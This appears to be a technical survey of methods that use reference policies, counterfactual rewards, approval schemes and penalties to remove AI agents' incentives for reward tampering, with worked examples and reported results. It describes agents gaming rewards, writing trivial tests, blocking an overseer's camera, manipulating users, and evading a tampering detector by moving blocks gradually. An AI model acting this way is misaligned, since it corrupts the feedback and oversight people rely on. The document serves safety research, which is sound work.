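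The online post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the method as a form of ordinary supervised learning. It says Paul Christiano had proposed the same technique, under the name "counterfactual oversight", for systems that imitate people. Random selection matters because predictably chosen training episodes might not represent the others.

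The same approach could estimate a counterfactual reward function. Designers would let the reference policy run in a random sample of episodes and record the reward function that users left in place at the end. They could then train a model to predict that function from facts known at the branch time. However, designers would have to run the reference policy to collect this data, so they could not use one that was too dangerous to try. The robot at the concert, for example, would have to check everybody's ID on some nights. Each example would also take a year to collect if users took that long to settle on a reward function.

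Randomisation also estimates only averages. In the example of the three moods, it would show that the user makes the correction two-thirds of the time under the reference policy, but not whether a particular correction she made after the agent acted would also have happened under that policy.

### Learning the intended reward directly

Designers can avoid estimating a reference world by having the agent learn the intended reward function itself. A direct Bayesian learner treats the parameters $\Theta_*$ as a hidden fact that its actions cannot change. It begins with prior probabilities $P(\Theta_*)$ and revises them using a likelihood function,

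$$P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta_*,S_t,A_t),$$

which gives the probability of each piece of feedback, depending on what the user wants and the situation in which the feedback arises.

The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood function from its data, and the designers have to specify it. They could assume that people act approximately rationally and so tend to choose actions that serve their goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not hold for feedback that the agent has tampered with. For example, a user the agent has drugged may approve of everything, whatever she wanted before.

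Suppose the agent starts with no view on whether the user wants diamonds or rocks, and its designers assume that every answer is independent and right nine times out of ten. An expert says "diamonds", which raises the probability of diamonds to 0.9. A fool, who always says "rocks", brings it back to 0.5. If the agent asks the fool again, the probability falls to 0.1. With a correct likelihood function, it would stay at 0.9 after both of the fool's answers, because the fool says "rocks" whatever the user wants.

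A direct learner that has become confident in the wrong answer may also dismiss the user's corrections as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its likelihood function, so that it would not resist repairs to the function.

A counterfactual agent can learn more of what it needs from observation. It can watch how advisers respond to questions and how the implemented reward function changes, then predict what would have happened under the reference policy. Its internal description of the user's wishes also matters less, because its reward depends on the predicted feedback, which stays the same if the designers relabel the possible values of $\Theta_*$.

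Everitt and colleagues expect the two approaches to need similar amounts of computation, and warn that both can need a lot. The counterfactual approach is easier for designers who can identify one trustworthy source of feedback but cannot describe every way feedback might go wrong. If they cannot find a policy that keeps to trustworthy sources, the simulated feedback will be corrupt too, even if the prediction is accurate.

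## Keeping trained systems close to a reference policy

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the policy, uses reference policies more simply than the counterfactual schemes do, because designers don't have to work out what would have happened if the reference policy had acted. They train the agent on the rewards it actually receives, and either penalise it for behaving differently from the reference policy or change which actions it gets feedback on.

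One common penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single decision, with agent's policy $\pi$ and reference policy $\bar\pi$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}.$$

The designers multiply the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy by a weight $\beta$ and subtract the result from the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reported in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models at the time were trained this way, with a reference policy that had learned only to predict text.

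Penalising an agent for departing from a reference policy can prevent harms that a counterfactual reward function leaves out. An agent with a counterfactual reward function may gain by interrogating its user, but the penalty discourages this if the reference policy would almost never interrogate anybody. The penalty also limits the damage when the reward function was wrong from the start.

However, the penalty does not remove the gain from tampering. Suppose tampering adds 1 to the reward at every later step, and the reference policy would tamper in one episode out of 1,000. With $\beta=1$, an agent that always tampers incurs a penalty of $\log 1000\approx 6.9$, which the added reward exceeds after seven steps. Under a counterfactual reward function, the same change to the reward parameters would not increase the agent's reward.

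The two approaches also need different reference policies. A counterfactual agent, like the robot at the concert entrance, never has to follow its reference policy, so the policy only has to attract good feedback. A penalised agent has to stay near its reference policy, which must therefore already do the job tolerably well. The penalty also discourages honest and manipulative reports equally if both are equally rare under the reference policy.

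### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the feedback and left the agent's behaviour unconstrained. In their setting, a supervisor scores actions by their likely long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected score at each step. The agent still has a reason to tamper because, for example, pressing a button that adds 10 to its next score may look better than working.

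One remedy is to draw two actions independently from the agent's current policy, which serves as the reference policy. The agent takes one action and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

Suppose the supervisor gives working a score of 1 and pressing the button a score of 0, and the agent currently does each half the time. If the agent got feedback on the action it took, it would receive 1 for working and 10 for pressing. Under decoupled approval, it presses the button half the time regardless of which action the feedback is about, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Working then gets an average score of 6 and pressing gets 5, so working still scores higher.

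The general argument covers policy gradients, a family of algorithms that make an action more likely in proportion to the score it receives. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true score, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the state $s'$ that the agent reaches. The average update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

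The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. This leaves the update that the agent would have received without tampering.

The researchers tested this in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. A network trained on secure rewards took the place of the human supervisor and did not penalise tampering.

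| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

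Much of the improvement came from using ordinary approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way considered only the next score, so they had no reason to look for blocks. They gathered apples until they came across a block, then threw it. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent trained on secure rewards, which could gain nothing by moving the blocks.

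The detector shows why penalising known forms of tampering is risky. It caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results date from 2020, and each figure averages only two training runs. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and it did not hold exactly in REALab. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score when the agent asks about those same actions, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. The supervisor must also judge actions that the agent does not take, which may be harder than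 judging results.

### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) use a reference policy to define reward hacking, which includes both gaming a reward function and tampering with it. They argue that designers usually write a reward function with some typical behaviour in mind, and that the function works well for that behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed is a good sign of short commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. An agent that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic moving freely but stops the cars on the ramps from ever arriving.

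The formal definition uses a policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps given less weight. Let $\tilde R$ be the implemented reward function, $R$ the intended one, and $J(\pi,R)$ the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$, weighted in the same way. The definition requires that $\tilde R$ and $R$ have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A policy optimised for $\tilde R$ is then hacking the reward if

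$$J(\pi,R)<J(\bar\pi,R).$$

This definition classifies an agent's behavior by its results, whereas a definition of tampering classifies it by how the agent influences its reward. An agent that edits its own reward function is therefore not hacking if it still does the job better than the reference policy, while one that leaves the function alone may be hacking if it does the job worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy:

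$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\bar\pi,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\bar\pi,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\bar\pi})}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\bar\pi}-1$ over the states and actions that the agent visits. The left side is the improvement the designers want but cannot measure. The right side is the improvement they can measure, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

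Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the implemented reward by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2=1$, the intended reward has risen by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2=4$, the bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8=-0.25$, so the intended reward may have fallen. The bound does not apply if the agent does anything the reference policy never does.

The penalty covers the states an agent reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the implemented reward function puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but it takes patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on actions alone, there is some environment in which the penalised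 objective improves while the intended reward falls. Penalising states as well makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, because its actions do not affect which prompt it sees.

They also prefer the chi-squared divergence to KL because it grows much faster as an agent's behaviour becomes rarer under the reference policy. If an agent always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in 1,000 decisions, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the square root of $\chi^2$ is about 32. If the reference policy takes it once in a million, the figures are 13.8 and 1,000.

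In practice, nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly for a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table shows the median intended reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on intended reward |
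|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n.a. |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. Agents trained with the occupancy penalty did better than the reference policy in all five environments, while the action penalty made no real difference in two of them. The gridworld is the closest example of tampering, because the agent can stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

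These figures use the best penalty weight the researchers found for each method, judged by the intended reward. Real designers could not choose the weight this way, because nobody can write down the intended reward function. The weight recommended in theory has the same problem, since it depends on $r$, the correlation between the implemented and intended rewards. If designers learn the implemented function from data on the reference policy's behaviour, they can at least put a lower bound on $r$. When the mean squared error is at most a tenth of the intended reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.9.

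In the pandemic results, the penalty for departing from the reference policy limited the agent to a slight improvement over that policy, although much better policies existed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments, a policy can improve on the reference policy under both reward functions while the bound never rises above zero. An agent that maximises the bound then does no better than copying the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues designed Modification-Considering Value Learning partly to avoid this trade-off.

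### Worst-case rewards and reward repair

Two later methods give the reference policy other roles. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use it to decide which intended reward functions are possible. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the implemented one over the reference policy's behaviour, and train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them. If $\tilde R$ is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

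$$r\,\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\bar\pi})-\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

This is again a reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, but the penalty is smaller when the departure raised the implemented reward. In the earlier example with $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. In states the reference policy never visits, the data don't constrain the reward, so the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

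Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in every environment they tested. This is expected, because they trained their agents for the worst case. They also found higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that the method is useful. A further version assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. Designers can use the worst-case weights to see which features their agent is most vulnerable to. The guarantee still assumes that the designers have chosen $r$ correctly.

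Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do not hold the agent near the reference policy at all. They use the reference policy as a source of contrasting examples for people to judge:

1. They train an agent on the current reward function.
2. They show people pairs of episodes, one from the agent and one from the reference policy, and ask which is better.
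3. They learn a correction from the answers, add it to the original reward function and start again.

The training favours leaving the original reward function unchanged where it ranks a pair of episodes correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the training favours lowering the reward for the worse episode over raising it for the better one. Designers tend to reward bad behaviour by mistake more often than they fail to reward good behaviour, so a few reductions may be enough to correct the function.

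The reference policy can be mediocre here because the finished agent doesn't have to resemble it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every alternative they tried on a set of reward-hacking tasks, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. They generated the preferences for these experiments with a formula based on the intended reward. Real people might be influenced, and the method does nothing to stop an agent from producing episodes that mislead them.

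### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

Designers would like to keep a language model's behaviour close to a trusted person's, but they can only keep it close to that of a network that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a penalty for departing from the network's behaviour can fail because of this difference.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator but a large one from the person being imitated. Suppose the person would never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it cannot rule the action out. An agent with the same action probabilities as the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

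Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might describe the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the person's past behaviour, there is a second program that adds an instruction to maximise reward once a certain event has happened. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the evidence equally well. The imitator therefore has to give the second program some weight, and how much less it gets than the first depends only on the length of the added instruction.

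Suppose the instruction adds 20 bits, an artificially small figure. The imitator then gives the reward-maximising plan a weight of roughly one in a million. An agent that follows the plan incurs a total KL penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. It only has to wait for an event that is new and simple to describe.

More demonstrations hardly help, because they reduce the supply of such events extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that aren't in any dataset.

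Because no real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a text predictor close to the best available at the time. The predictor tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also did not establish that reward-maximising plans are simple in practice, which the theorem requires.

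Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do. This changes the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person acting, it is unlikely with the imitator acting. The proof assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This assumption fails if a user treats requests from a machine differently from requests from a colleague. The exact imitator is also impossible to compute, and they had no way to test an approximation.

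### Deferring to mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor when it loses confidence. The mentor can be a person or another AI system. It must know something safe to do but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action.

Real rewards in this scheme lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. Suppose $L=100$, and the agent has learned that its usual routine yields about 0.9 per step. An unfamiliar plan might yield 1 per step forever, or −100 per step forever. The plan is worth trying only if the chance of −100 is below about one in a thousand, and the agent cannot be that sure about a situation it has never seen. If the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.

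Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. At step $t$ this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

Their safety guarantee is that the reward-maximising part of the agent will not bring about any event that is simple to describe unless a mentor has already done so. Suppose that no mentor at the warehouse has ever opened the file containing the robot's reward parameters. The guarantee then covers opening the file, as long as a short program can recognise that event. If a mentor opens the file once to repair it, the guarantee no longer covers opening it. It may still cover writing false values into the file, but only if that more specific event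 is also simple enough to describe.

The mentors act as a reference policy for what the agent may do first. Their past actions set the limit, so nobody has to estimate what they would have done in a given situation. The theorem applies to an agent that reasons with a universal prior over all computable environments, a prior that no real computer can calculate exactly.

### Cutting multi-step paths without a reference policy

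An agent can also lose the incentive to plan a tampering strategy if training never rewards it for later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this approach myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step $i$, the agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from all later steps.

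In the causal influence diagram, the method removes the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. It does this without a reference policy or a simulated reference world. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no control incentive on those states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The overseer must give approval without seeing how the action turned out. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

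One MONA experiment uses a gridworld in which a camera watches the agent move blocks. The agent is meant to score with one block, but an ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera first and then score twice. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this. Obstructing the camera is worthwhile only because of the extra score that follows, so a MONA agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves of it.

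In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them, so the first step affected how the second was evaluated. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen. Ten training runs with each method showed this pattern.

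MONA does not prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its next action. The REALab agents trained on approval without decoupling had much the same design, and they threw every block they came across. Decoupled approval addresses that weakness, so designers could combine it with MONA.

The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. A robot trained this way will report a scratched floor if the overseer expects the report to be useful, even though the robot gains nothing from the correction that follows. But it will not discover a good long-term plan whose value the overseer does not see. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still too small to justify that loss.

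## When the reference policy is a poor standard

An agent can predict the reference world accurately, have no incentive to tamper, and still do harm because its designers chose a bad reference policy. The worked examples below use published setups where possible, and each includes the best available remedy.

### The reference policy learns too little

Suppose that both parents in the career gridworld would say "doctor", but the reference policy visits neither of them. As before, the agent is left with Armstrong and colleagues' even mixture of the two reward functions, so it goes north for a nominal 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have named, it earns −0.1, when going south would have earned 0.9.

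The standard agent gets the same two figures, 4.9 and −0.1, in the published experiment, but for a different reason. It avoids the parents because their answer would lower its reward. The counterfactual agent ignores them because its final objective is the even mixture whatever they think. It would go north even if it heard both parents say "doctor". If the reference policy asked the mother, an agent unsure of her answer might also begin with an even mixture, but it could gain by finding out what she would say. When the reference policy asks nobody, information about the parents' wishes is no use to the agent.

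Asking most of the time may not be enough. Suppose the reference policy asks a parent with probability $q$ and otherwise asks nobody. The doctor's function then has weight $(1+q)/2$ and the banker's has weight $(1-q)/2$, so the agent goes south only if

$$\frac{1+q}{2}>10\cdot\frac{1-q}{2},\qquad\text{that is, if } q>\tfrac{9}{11}\approx0.82.$$

A reference policy that asks four times out of five still leads the agent to choose the money. The banker's function gives ten times as much reward, so even a small weight on it can determine what the agent does.

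The remedy is a reference policy that asks more questions. It could ask both parents and then ask follow-up questions without burdening the users, because the agent never has to follow it. However, the designers must know in advance which questions matter. If the policy asks about careers but not about working hours, the agent uses the designers' default for working hours.

Designers can also choose that default more carefully. If they rescale both reward functions so that reaching the right object is worth 1, the even mixture gives 0.4 for going north and 0.4 for going south. The agent still has no basis for choosing between them, but it no longer favours the money just because the banker's function uses larger numbers.

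### The reference world misses real corrections

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore an actual update to its reward function if the user would not have made that update under the reference policy. The rocks-and-diamonds board shows how this could happen. As before, under the reference policy the agent would go to the user and stay there, and the user would set the parameters to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Suppose the agent pushes the diamond into the goal area, and the user sees it there, realises that it is glass and changes the diamond parameter to −1.

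In the reference world, nobody brings the user the supposed diamond, so she never finds out that it is glass and the parameter stays at +1. The agent therefore leaves the glass in the goal area, where it scores +1 per step by the counterfactual reward function but −1 by the one the user has just corrected.

Even if the agent understands the correction, its score depends on what she would have asked for if she hadn't seen the glass. If she had disliked diamonds all along, and would have said so to a robot standing beside her, the correction would be evidence about the reference world and the agent would follow it. The agent ignores corrections that only its own work could have prompted.

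Designers often need to correct a reward function in response to what the agent does. As Armstrong and colleagues describe, they usually start with a simple reward function, watch the agent find an easy way to score highly without doing what they wanted, and then refine the function. If the reference policy never finds the exploit, nobody in the reference world makes the refinement.

Here the user could use Everitt and colleagues' fallback, which replaces the learning process with one that returns the implemented reward function. On the board, the agent would then read −1 for diamonds and remove the glass.

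Armstrong and colleagues expect a process to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A process with a replacement switch is of this kind, because the agent's behaviour affects whether the user decides to use the switch. Under the fallback, the user is protected only because the agent plans as though the switch did not exist, and so does not try to influence that decision.

The user also has to notice that the agent is ignoring her. The replacement is drastic because the agent then accepts every change to the implemented function, including an intruder's. A milder repair would keep the learning process and install a better reference policy, such as one that first brings the user the diamond and then waits for her opinion. The reference world would then include her discovery.

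### The reference world is abnormal

People react when a machine they rely on stops working, and their reactions can change the counterfactual reward function. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 10 for each box it delivers, and its designers choose inaction as the reference policy. In the reference world, a supervisor finds the robot standing still, decides it is too cautious, and adds a reward of 1 for every metre it travels. In the actual world, the robot works normally and nobody changes its reward function.

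In an hour, the robot can deliver six boxes while travelling 300 metres, or travel 1,000 metres empty. The counterfactual reward function gives 360 for the deliveries (60 for the boxes and 300 for the distance) and 1,000 for the empty driving, so the robot drives up and down the aisles all day. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the robot's prediction is correct. The supervisor's change was a reasonable response to a robot that would not move, but this robot already moves, so the change is a poor instruction for it.

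In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem for oracles. Suppose an oracle answers as if it did not exist, so that it has no reason to make self-fulfilling predictions. People in that imagined world still want an answer, so they have a reason to build another oracle. The first oracle must then predict the effects of the second one's answer, and the second may reason in the same way about a third. The chain can still end in a self-fulfilling prediction.

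Designers could specify a world where nobody can build oracles, but it might differ too much from the real one to be useful. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a world without AI might still produce good AI safety research, but would not produce good policies for delaying AI development. They also know of no way to train an oracle on such a world, because nobody can arrange for some questions to be settled there.

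#### What "if the agent had done nothing" means

An agent can also produce an abnormal reference world by misreading the instruction to imagine one. Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* (2021) uses the example of a juror in a murder trial. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. If the juror supposes that there was no brawl but still has to explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did, the best explanation may be a conspiracy. That would suggest somebody is framing the accused, so the juror acquits him, although the judge did not intend the jury to reason this way.

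The post distinguishes four readings of such an instruction:

- In the causal reading, the juror sets the fact to its new value and cuts it off from its causes, but still has to explain everything observed afterwards.
- In the evidential reading, the juror treats the new value as something learned, so its causes need explaining as well.
- In the closest-world reading, the juror may give up some observations and imagine a trial in which nobody mentioned a brawl.
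- In the closest-model reading, the juror reasons like somebody who knows less about the case. This suits a juror who saw the brawl and could hardly imagine it away.

If a warehouse robot assumed it had been idle but still had to explain the boxes on the shelves, it might conclude that an unknown machine had delivered them. Everitt and colleagues' procedure avoids this because the agent interprets its observations before replacing its policy with the reference policy. The robot first infers that it delivered the boxes itself, so those deliveries don't happen in the reference world, where it is idle.

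The evidential reading is especially risky when the agent rarely behaves like the reference policy. Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's (2015) *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose the robot stands still on one day in 100 because of a power cut, and chooses to stand still on only one day in 10,000. If it treats "I stood still today" as evidence, it becomes about 99% sure there was a power cut and predicts the feedback people would give during one. If it only replaces its own actions with standing still, the probability of a power cut stays at 1%.

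#### Making the reference world ordinary

The simplest remedy is to imagine the agent replaced rather than removed. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing it with a simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. In the warehouse, the designers could use a reference policy that carries boxes slowly by a fixed route. The supervisor would then have no reason to add a reward for movement, so deliveries would be worth 60 per hour and empty driving would be worth nothing.

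Designers can also make the reference case routine. If the robot stands idle during randomly chosen hours, the supervisor gets used to it and stops treating an idle robot as broken. Random selection also keeps those hours representative, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted for oracles. But an idle hour is much easier to make routine than an idle year, so this works best for reference worlds that branched off recently.

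Even an ordinary reference world differs from the actual one. In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant notes that once people read an oracle's answer, they are no longer in the world it predicted, so the answer could be badly wrong. Another replies that the error may be small if the oracle is not trying to cause it. The design does not guarantee this, because the error depends on how people behave.

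### The reference policy misbehaves

In Farquhar and colleagues' barging example, the agent leaves the person alone because its objective holds the person's position fixed. Suppose the designers instead use a policy baseline whose reference policy barges whenever somebody blocks the short path. At the agent's first decision, the person is still on the path. From the next step on, the objective treats the person as being in the river, because the reference policy would have pushed them there. The values below follow from the published payoffs.

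| Plan | Value if the reference policy leaves the person alone | Value if the reference policy barges | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | Reward 1 |
| Try the short path twice | 0 | 10 | The person is still there, reward 0 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 0 | 10 | The person is in the river, reward 10 |

Trying the short path twice now has the same value as barging, and both look far better than the long path. If the agent tries the short path, it finds the person still in the way. At its next decision, it again expects the path to be clear one step later, because the reference policy would barge. This can repeat until the ice cream has melted.

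If the agent breaks the tie the other way, it pushes the person into the river. It still has no incentive to push them, because it expects the path to clear whatever it does. But the objective no longer gives it a reason to prefer the long path, which kept the person safe.

Branching the reference world only once, at the start of the episode, does not help. By the second step, the objective already places the person in the river, so the short path appears to give an immediate reward of 10. An agent with even a slight preference for earlier rewards walks into the person repeatedly.

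Farquhar and colleagues specify that the policy baseline should come from a trustworthy default policy, which rules out a reference policy that barges. Standing still would meet this requirement, because the reference policy does not have to reach the ice cream.

Bad changes to a person's tastes or political beliefs are harder to recognise than a person landing in a river. Designers use reference policies for tastes and beliefs because they cannot say which changes would be bad, so they may not notice when a reference policy causes bad ones. A reference policy that has learned to imitate people may also misbehave in situations that nobody tested.

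### The protected state is unstable

Even a well-chosen reference policy only removes the agent's reason to change the protected state. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that the agent may still behave as though it had that reason. They criticize a scheme by Carey and co-authors for a system that chooses posts. The scheme predicts the clicks users would have made with their original opinions.

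Armstrong and Gorman give an example from mobile games. The system matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking. To remove the incentive, the designers have the system predict what the player would spend if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

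This works if the match changes only the ranking. Suppose a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword are equally good, and the player knows it. The player learns that swords are useful by losing to either one. With the original ranking restored, the player would buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the more expensive sword.

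Now suppose the more expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to it makes the player rank the mace too highly and also teaches the player how to use one. The system has no data on players who have learned to use the mace but kept their original ranking, so any prediction of what such a player would buy is a guess. The table uses illustrative prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Has the system seen this case? | Predicted spending if the ranking decides | Predicted spending if the skill decides |
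|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Inflated | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | No | 5 | 20 |

Both rules fit everything the system has observed. If it has learned that the ranking decides, it predicts 5 for either opponent and has no reason to prefer the mace. If it has learned that skill decides, it uses skill as a stand-in for the ranking, predicts 20, and pushes the mace on every newcomer, as it did before the designers intervened.

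More data may include some of the missing cases, but those cases could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of all players on that one artist.

#### Replies to the objection

In reply to the critics, the scheme's designers agree that removing a control incentive does not make a variable safe from influence. They had already changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to separate deliberate control from side effects. One critic answers that the danger is greater than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as though it were manipulating the player on purpose.

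Another commenter gives an example in which the scheme does help. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and users leave as soon as they decline one. They accept a post about cats half the time. They accept a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but anyone who does so becomes fascinated by pandas and accepts every later panda post. By these figures, five panda posts get 2.0 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97. If the system's calculation leaves out the new fascination, its estimate for pandas falls to 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats instead.

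The same commenter suggests restoring the original value of the player's skill as well as the ranking. This removes one stand-in, but there may be others, and each restored value makes the system worse at predicting what people will actually buy. If designers restored enough values, they might as well choose opponents at random, which the commenter notes would be easier.

A perfect model would solve the problem of the stand-in, but the agent could still harm an unstable state. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that interests a user because of their present views and also radicalises them. Suppose such an article has a 60% chance of a click, and a harmless one has a 50% chance. Whenever the two come up, a path-specific recommender chooses the first because it is more likely to be clicked, and gives no weight to its effect on the user's views.

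They answer that stability is a matter of degree, which designers have to judge from experience, although a single example of ordinary behaviour causing harm can show that a state is unstable. They propose using path-specific agents as a research tool, since any harm that remains after the incentive is removed must have another source. In their own recommendation experiment, some preference drift remained.

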